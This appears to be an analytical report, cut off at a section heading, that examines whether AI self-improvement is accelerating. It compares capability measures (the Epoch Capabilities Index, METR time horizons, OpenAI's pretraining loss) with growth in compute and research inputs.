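# Is AI self-improvement accelerating? Measuring capability gains against growth in R&amp;D inputs

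## What accelerating self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to develop more capable AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s, and by 2026 it describes ordinary work at the largest AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of the company's research staff.

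Such a loop could speed up progress, since better systems do better research, which in turn yields better systems. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because AI companies have also been spending more, hiring more and buying more computing power, which would have made their models more capable even without any help from AI.

### Where gains in capability come from

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power and data, or by improving the software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the effect of scale with two OpenAI models. GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2, but it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used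 to train a model. Developers can increase it by spending more money or waiting for better chips.

Software covers nearly everything else: the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools. Data falls into both categories. Training on more text usually goes with using more compute, but researchers count better selection and cleaning of data as a software gain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that better data may account for most of what the literature calls "algorithmic progress".

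Better algorithms come from human researchers, experimental compute and, most recently, research inference. Experimental compute is the computing power used for trial runs rather than for a released model. Research inference is the computing power a lab uses to run AI systems that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as inputs to algorithmic progress and adds that the value of research inference depends on how capable the AI is. This creates a feedback loop, because better algorithms make models more capable and those models then work on the next round of algorithms. Training compute, by contrast, raises capability whether or not AI has any part in the research.

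Researchers compare gains from hardware with gains from ideas by measuring both in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. A year later it has four times the compute, and its methods need only a third as much compute for the same result, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute has grown by 4 × 3 = 12 times. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

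This arithmetic assumes that an improvement in software saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. As Epoch AI points out, some of the most important innovations save a far larger share in large runs, so some of the apparent progress from new ideas may come from scaling up a few old ones.

The other tool is elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If a lab hires 10 per cent more researchers, changes nothing else, and finds algorithmic improvements 4 per cent faster, the elasticity of its rate of discovery with respect to staff is about 0.4. An elasticity of 1 would mean that output rises in proportion to the input. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, so the strength of the feedback loop from AI is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms multiplied by the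 elasticity of research with respect to capability.

### Rapid, faster, automated and self-sustaining

Much of the confusion about AI self-improvement comes from treating four different claims as one: that AI progress is rapid, that it is getting faster, that AI has taken over AI research, and that the acceleration can sustain itself.

Progress is rapid when the growth rate is high, and it accelerates when the growth rate rises. The figures below show effective compute for two hypothetical labs, with the base-10 logarithm beside each value.

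| Year | Lab A | Logarithm | Lab B | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 8,000 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 640,000 | 5.8 |

Suppose Lab A multiplies its effective compute by ten every year. Its progress is very rapid but not speeding up, because the growth rate is constant. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances represent equal multiples, though on an ordinary chart it curves steeply upward and can look like acceleration. Suppose Lab B instead multiplies its effective compute by 10 in the first year, then by 20, 40 and 80 in the next three. Its growth is faster than exponential, so its line on a logarithmic chart bends upward. Some capability scores already behave roughly like logarithms of effective compute, so a straight line on an ordinary chart of those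 scores means steady exponential growth in effective compute.

Full automation concerns who does the research, which Lab B's figures don't show. Cunningham and colleagues define a version of it based only on ability, in which AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company might reach that point and still employ people, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Automation also doesn't guarantee continued acceleration. Progress could settle at a higher but constant speed, or speed up and then slow down. Forethought therefore assumes that AI research is fully automated and asks whether progress would keep accelerating from there.

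Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant. Lab B would not qualify if it had to double its staff every year to get those figures. Because the definition allows human labour as long as it stays constant, a lab with a fixed number of human researchers could in principle qualify before it had automated everything, while a fully automated lab could fail to qualify. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) supports a similar view with a different model, in which self-amplification begins when the whole research system crosses a stability threshold that does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

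### One term, several meanings

People have used "recursive self-improvement" to describe almost all of these. A research note from METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, sorts current uses of the term into three groups. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others require the feedback to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The strictest use covers only AI that improves itself fully autonomously.

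The second use appears in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and no friction reduces the gains. By that standard, Lambert expects no recursive self-improvement soon, but agrees that models are already central to building their successors. The third use appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says the company has not reached that point.

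These differences produce disagreements that are only verbal. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and described that process as recursive self-improvement. By Anthropic's own definition, recursive self-improvement still had not begun a month later. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has since acknowledged both a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI labs speeds up and the gains compound. He is quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of usage since 1965. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise separates fully autonomous loops from weak ones that still involve people, and describes the weak ones as arguably already at work.

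The broad sense is the most useful for measurement because it leaves the strength of the feedback to be estimated. The rest of this report uses the term in that sense and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stronger claim.

### Good's inference

A well-known argument for the stronger claim comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion (quoted in Cunningham et al.).

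The premises establish only that each generation can design a better one, not how much better it will be or how long the work will take. Research often gets harder as it advances, because people find the easy ideas first, so progress speeds up only if the researchers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of what remains to be found. Suppose that each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and that the first needs 12 months to design the second. If every further generation takes three times as much research as the last, the intervals lengthen from 12 months to 18 and then 27. Machines still design better machines, as Good said, but progress slows down. If every further generation takes only one and a half times as much research, the intervals shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to less than 7. In theory, an endless series of generations would then fit into 48 months,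 which is an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

The philosopher David Chalmers later made the missing premise explicit as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems" (quoted in Cunningham). Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) reframed the question as one about the returns from reinvesting intelligence in making more of it.

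Experience in other fields is a reason not to take the premise for granted. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. This evidence doesn't settle the question for AI, because better AI adds to the supply of researchers in a way that better seeds do not. How strongly AI progress responds to research effort therefore has to be estimated from data. The relevant measure is the return to research, which compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the research effort behind it.

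A self-improvement loop can also stall because one input fails to keep up with the others. AI may write code ever faster while experiments wait for computing power, or while people are still needed to choose which experiments to run. Interconnects notes that a researcher gains a great deal from directing three or four agents at once, but few could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. *From AGI to ASI* adds that work in the physical world, such as making better chips, cannot speed up without limit. These bottlenecks may be temporary, and AI may learn to do some of the work that now holds it back. They are reasons not to call an intelligence explosion unquestionable, as Good did, but they are far from proof that one cannot happen.

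### Three causes of a rising curve

If theory cannot settle the question, we can look at the record of AI capability over time, but different processes can produce the same curve. For example, at the end of year 2, Lab B's figures are 1, 10 and 200. Its growth has doubled from tenfold to twentyfold a year, which has at least three possible explanations.

Capability may have accelerated because the lab expanded its training runs or research staff faster than in the year before, even if its research became no more effective. If capability rises with the logarithm of these inputs, then at the same research effectiveness, inputs growing at a constant percentage rate produce steady capability gains, and the gains accelerate only if that rate increases.

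A one-time advance would look the same at that date. A new training method might double the lab's effective compute once, after which growth returns to tenfold a year and the series continues 2,000, then 20,000. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a real case. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures of capability showed progress speeding up relative to a straight trend from 2023 onward. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, though several other curves fitted almost as well. In that fit, reasoning models came with a sudden jump, as expected from a one-time advance, but also with a trend two to three times as steep, which a single jump cannot explain.

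The third possibility is feedback from AI, which might take the series to 8,000 and then 640,000. Nobody could tell from the figures up to year 2 which of these futures will follow, and real records are noisier than this invented one.

The causes also overlap. OpenAI found that its researchers ran more experiments per person in 2026 as they used coding agents more, but it notes that available computing power had also grown considerably. Revenue can create feedback too, because a more capable model earns more money, which pays for more chips to train the next model. This appears in the company's accounts as a rise in inputs, even though earlier AI progress helped cause it.

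An indicator that can separate the three therefore has to compare capability with the inputs that produced it, over enough time to distinguish a jump from a lasting change of slope. It also has to estimate how much AI adds to research and whether that contribution grows as models improve. This last part is the least developed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that existing evaluations measure parts of the loop without identifying how a gain in AI's research ability affects the productivity of later development. The most direct attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the assessors were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent speed-up. They tentatively attributed about 80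 per cent of it to AI assistance, and thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

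## Capability indices and time horizons

Comparing capability with inputs requires a numerical measure of capability. Researchers usually get one from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, but a single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 per cent, so the benchmark only distinguishes the models in between. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI does this by statistically estimating how hard each benchmark is, while METR times people on the tasks it gives to models.

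### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gives each model a single score. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model two units above that level scores 88 per cent and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent.

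Nobody can observe C, D or α directly. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the values that best reproduced those scores. This works because the tests have models in common. Suppose models A and B took an easy test, and models B and C took a hard one. B's two results show how much harder the second test is, so the fit can compare A with C even though they never took the same test. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force scores to rise steadily over time.

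The equation does not determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every α. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale is set by the freezing and boiling points of water. A 10-point gain is therefore half the distance between those two models, but because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130.

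Reducing ability to a single number hides differences in how models perform across benchmarks. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A company's position on the index therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the index includes.

### How the time horizon works

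*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which the model has a 50 per cent success rate. The original version used 170 tasks: 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours.

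METR first had professionals attempt most of the tasks, which took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. The average time of the successful attempts became the length of the task, and researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

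probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with measured human time t in place of estimated difficulty. Both h and β are fitted for each model. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would complete about 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, would be about 12 minutes. This gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons.

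The tasks were self-contained software problems with automatic scoring, and the models did worse on the messier ones, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any two hours of someone's job. The horizon also depends on which people are timed. On issues from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. If every human completion time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the growth rate would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

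Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240) from GPT-2, at two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes. But o3 lay clearly above that trend, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, November 2026) put the doubling time at four months, and estimates limited to models from 2024 and 2025 put it at about three and a half. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, compared with 8 for every four months and nearly 11 for every three and a half.

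### The break in 2024

The ECI's trend steepened at about the same time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the leading models, estimating the date of the bend from the data. The best fit had the bend in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast.

On its own, this is weak evidence. When Ho and colleagues ran their procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one in 38 per cent of cases on average, and the acceleration in the real data fell just short of their twofold threshold. The date is also odd, because April 2024 is several months before reasoning models, the usual explanation, became common. This may be a result of the method, since a sudden jump in scores can make the bend appear earlier if the two parts of the line have to meet.

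Epoch AI's April 2026 study was a more careful test. It covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers compared eight curves for each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because the bend can be set to zero. Epoch AI therefore allowed a bend only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters under a standard statistical criterion. To test how well all eight curves predicted new data, the researchers fitted each one to the early data, measured its errors on models released in the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. They also checked that more frequent model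 releases had not created an apparent speed-up.

The first three metrics showed the acceleration described earlier, with a separate, steeper line for reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) has not targeted those conditions. WeirdML also had only about 12 months of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

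The three metrics that did accelerate give heavy weight to programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train models on them. The acceleration may therefore be real without extending to AI capability as a whole.

The 2024 acceleration in the ECI trend may also have begun at a single company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the trend by developer and found that the acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year but had a similar one, about twofold, in late 2025. On this reading, each company doubled its speed once and the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, rather than the leading edge of the industry doubling its speed twice.

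### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for capability progress that is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessors estimated Anthropic's progress on AECI, its internal version of the ECI, at roughly twice the earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

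"Twice as fast" has a definite meaning only if one unit represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Temperature has this property, since an increase from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as one from 20 to 30. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmarks can show with some confidence that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

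In the ECI, the spacing between scores comes from the assumed S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with an α of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 88 to 95 per cent. Other curves would give different distances, and the data provide little basis for choosing between them. Lewis points out that the fit was just as good when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, but accepts that this choice barely affects the broad picture. A more serious problem is that the method assumes the same curve shape for every benchmark, varying only its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores provide little more than a ranking.

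Time horizons are measured in minutes, but it is not plausible that equal increases in minutes represent equal gains in capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If each minute counted equally, that single update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. It is more believable to describe the gain as 1.3 doublings.

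Lewis also suggests why horizons grow exponentially. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. If so, a model whose ability rises at a steady rate will have an exponentially growing horizon because of how people slow down on hard problems. This explanation fits the evidence on human response times, but it doesn't prove that ability rises steadily. Someone who thinks time is the proper measure of ability can describe the same data as exponential improvement.

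Each doubling of a time horizon may not represent an equal gain in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

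Suppose a company's best model has a time horizon of 8 minutes, and the horizon quadruples every year. Suppose also that the difficulty scale below adds half a point for each doubling up to 32 minutes and a full point for each doubling after that. This is a milder version of the pattern that Nguyen and Fithian found.

| Year | Horizon in minutes | Doublings since year 0 | Difficulty points |
|---|---|---|---|
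| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 128 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 512 | 6 | 5 |

Progress measured in doublings is steady at two a year. Measured in difficulty points, it rises from one point a year to two after year 1 and then stays at that rate, much like the break of 2024. Measured in minutes, the rate of progress quadruples every year. All three scales put the models in the same order, so no ranking of models could show which scale is right.

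### Whether the scales agree for good reasons

Growth in the ECI and the time horizon accelerated at roughly the same time and by a similar amount, which would be surprising if each scale were distorted in its own way. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). In their conversion, a one-unit increase in capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times longer. Applying this to the rates of capability growth before and after April 2024 gives horizon doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to the change from seven months to four or less in METR's own data.

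The agreement is weaker evidence if both scales are distorted in the same way. Lewis thinks they may be, because harder, multi-step tests replaced simpler ones in both at about the time reasoning models appeared. Multi-step tests widen the gaps between models. Suppose one model completes each step correctly 90 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent. They are 5 points apart on a single step, but on a ten-step task where every step must succeed, the first succeeds 35 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent, a gap of 25 points. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, studies this decline in success with task length in METR's data.

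METR's scale shows a break of this kind at a raw score of around 25 per cent, where progress speeds up. At about that score, models have finished the very short tasks and begin on the longer ones. Kwa and colleagues also noticed a jump in success rates between these two groups of tasks. In the ECI, Lewis found that benchmarks published from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones.

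Sharper tests don't necessarily distort the ECI, because the method estimates α for each benchmark and corrects for it. But if the new tests also concentrate on skills that suit reasoning models, the index will increasingly measure those skills. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The pattern would look the same if the newer benchmarks really were sharper and the correction worked. Older benchmarks might also seem blunt only because most of the tested models already score near the maximum. WeirdML fits Lewis's account, since it is a single benchmark with no switch from older to newer tests, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well.

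If the bend were built into the scale at a certain level, each company's trend should bend when its models pass that level. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached 2.26 in 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1 at 2.28. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's models reached this level without the acceleration that OpenAI's had shown. This is evidence against a bend at a fixed level, but the tests could still favour a particular style of training, which the two companies may have adopted at different times.

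More recent measures don't all agree. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's base models have improved at text prediction about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. But according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither the ECI nor METR's MCI, another capability measure, shows a matching acceleration. The agreement over 2024 is good evidence that models began to improve faster on the tasks in these tests, but much weaker evidence that capability in general began to grow twice as fast.

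### Converting points into time

Another way to deal with arbitrary units is to express a gain as the time it would have taken at an earlier pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) does this for two pairs of Anthropic models whose scores differ by 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points within each pair. At the recent trend of 29 points a year, that gap equals about three weeks of progress. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a year of progress after April 2024 equaled 1.95 years at the previous rate.

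Gains are easier to understand in weeks or years of progress than in points, but converting them still assumes that the scale has equal intervals. In the invented example above, the gain in year 3 equals one year of progress at the year-1 rate if the unit is doublings, two years if it is difficulty points and 16 years if it is minutes. The method extends the old trend into a range that the old models never reached, and the time they would have needed to cross it depends on how the scale is spaced there.

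The choice of scale doesn't affect comparisons between two developers over the same range of capability. If one company took 12 months to go from an ECI of 130 to 140 and another took six, the second was twice as fast over that range on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. This method can't measure acceleration at the frontier, because the best models pass through each range only once. A claim that frontier progress has doubled in speed therefore always depends on the scale, and it is more convincing if the people making it chose the scale before they saw the result.

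### When the tests run out

All these methods also need tests that are hard enough. On a benchmark with an α of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88 per cent and a model four units above it scores 98 per cent. A few errors in the answer key can hide such a small difference in score, even though the difference in capability is large. The ECI then depends on the newest and hardest benchmarks, whose difficulty is least certain because few models have done well on them. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

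Time horizons fail in a similar way. If a model completes more than half of even the longest tasks, its 50 per cent point lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. METR has responded by adding long tasks. Its revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, but the upper end of the confidence interval was still 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

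The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for tasks that take people 16 hours to five days. Calibrating 30 tasks that each take a 40-hour week, with three people timed on each, would require 3,600 hours of human work, more than METR spent on all the human attempts behind the original time horizon.

Task length is only one of the difficulties in measuring capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than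 people. Choosing a research direction also depends on judgement. No program can mark the answer, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. This skill matters a great deal for self-improvement, but a test suite with automatic scoring leaves it out.

Saturation can bias a test for acceleration in either direction. When scores are close to a benchmark's maximum, a real speed-up looks like a slowdown. Adding harder benchmarks restores room for improvement but also changes what the scale measures, possibly during a speed-up.

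Some analysts fill the gap by estimating a model's time horizon from its ECI score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference is expected, because real work is messier than METR's tasks, and a constant ratio would not affect the growth rate. But Naam found that the ratio was increasing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated trend between June and October 2026.

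## Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Pretraining loss is a base model's average error in predicting unseen text. A base model is a language model that has finished its main training run but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Measuring loss requires no answer key or human timings, and loss can keep falling after models have mastered every benchmark. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has held up well as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. AI companies rarely publish their loss figures, but OpenAI did so in November 2026 and Anthropic followed two weeks later. OpenAI's figures show the sharpest acceleration in any public measure of AI progress.

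### From probabilities to loss

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 1/2 after reading "I", then gives "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

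loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". Here the perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Loss also measures compression. An ideal code needs three bits to store a token with a probability of 1/8 but only one bit for a token with a probability of 1/2, so a model that predicts text better can compress it into a smaller file. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor and argues that most other AI methods harness the intelligence it creates. On that view, progress in compression is central to progress in AI.

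The test text must be new to the model, because a model that has memorised a passage will predict it well without being more capable. This rules out most public text. *GPT 4.5*, notes on remarks by the team that built OpenAI's model of that name, records that the company's best test set had been its internal code, because it was not available online. The team joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", referring to the single repository that holds all of a company's code.

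### Why loss should fall more slowly

Loss falls in a regular way as training runs get bigger. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues found that it follows a power law in computing power, data and the size of the model, a result that the podcast CoRecursive summarises. For training compute C, researchers often write the relationship as

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E is the part of the text that no model could predict, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Suppose E is 0, α is 0.05 and a first model has a loss of 1.

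| Training compute | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute reduces pretraining loss by less than the one before, so if a lab multiplied its compute by ten every year, its loss would fall a little more slowly each year. The same is true of effective compute, which counts better algorithms and data as extra compute. If the constants in this relationship stay the same, loss can fall faster only when effective compute grows at a faster percentage rate.

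A steeper fall in pretraining loss is more informative than a steeper rise in a capability index such as the ECI. Loss has a natural unit, and its curve should flatten if R&D inputs grow at a steady exponential rate. The spacing of the ECI's scale is a statistical choice, and a different choice could remove a bend in its curve.

### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of the company's code. He acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

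Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026, fell a long way by GPT-6.2, and was lower still in an unreleased internal model.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it did in more than five years at the old one. They point out that standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

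Under the power law above, a change of this size requires effective compute to grow much faster. With an α of 0.05 and no floor, effective compute has to grow about 1.6-fold to lower the loss from 0.900 to 0.878, one year's drop at the old rate. It has to grow about 45-fold to lower the loss from 0.900 to 0.744, one year's drop at the new rate. The true constants for OpenAI's code may be quite different, and Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the difficulties of using loss. But if the constants stayed the same, the growth rate of effective compute must have risen at least sevenfold, whatever their values.

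The figure of seven is less certain than the acceleration, because it comes from dividing by a very small number. If the old rate had been 0.044 a year, the ratio would be about three and a half. One possible source of error is a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If an old tokenizer splits a file into 100 tokens and a new one splits it into 80, a model with a total error of 90 over the file has a loss of 0.90 per token with the old tokenizer and 1.125 with the new one, though its predictions are equally good. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, the early curve understates progress. That would exaggerate the ratio, but it couldn't explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

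Code may also be an unrepresentative test. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) avoided a similar problem by comparing models on benchmarks, because they considered loss on a fixed dataset unusable for models trained on different data. The best evidence against this concern comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, in which Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. The results for the three kinds of text correlated strongly, so code is unlikely to be a misleading test in general. However, the sample included none of OpenAI's recent closed models, and extra training on code could explain part of the bend even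 with a strong correlation.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. This matters less for comparisons between models, because every model predicts the same sample. If the sample contains unusually difficult code, all the losses will be too high, but the differences between models will change much less.

### Two years of research at once

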